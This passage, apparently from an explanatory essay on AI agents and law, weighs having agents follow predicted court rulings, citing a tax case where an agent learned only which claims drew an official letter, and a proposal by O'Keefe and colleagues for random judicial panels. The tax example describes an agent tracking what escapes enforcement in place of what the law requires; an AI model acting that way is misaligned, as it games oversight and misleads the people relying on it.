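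An agent could instead follow its best prediction of what a court would decide. This would have helped in the tax case, because the agent had learned only which claims drew a letter, and a court might well reject a claim that the office had let through. However, courts rarely hear cases about some of the rules that bind governments, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about giving individual judges too much power. If one judge's ruling changed how every agent read "reasonable costs", a mistake could affect millions of tax returns before an appeal. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.
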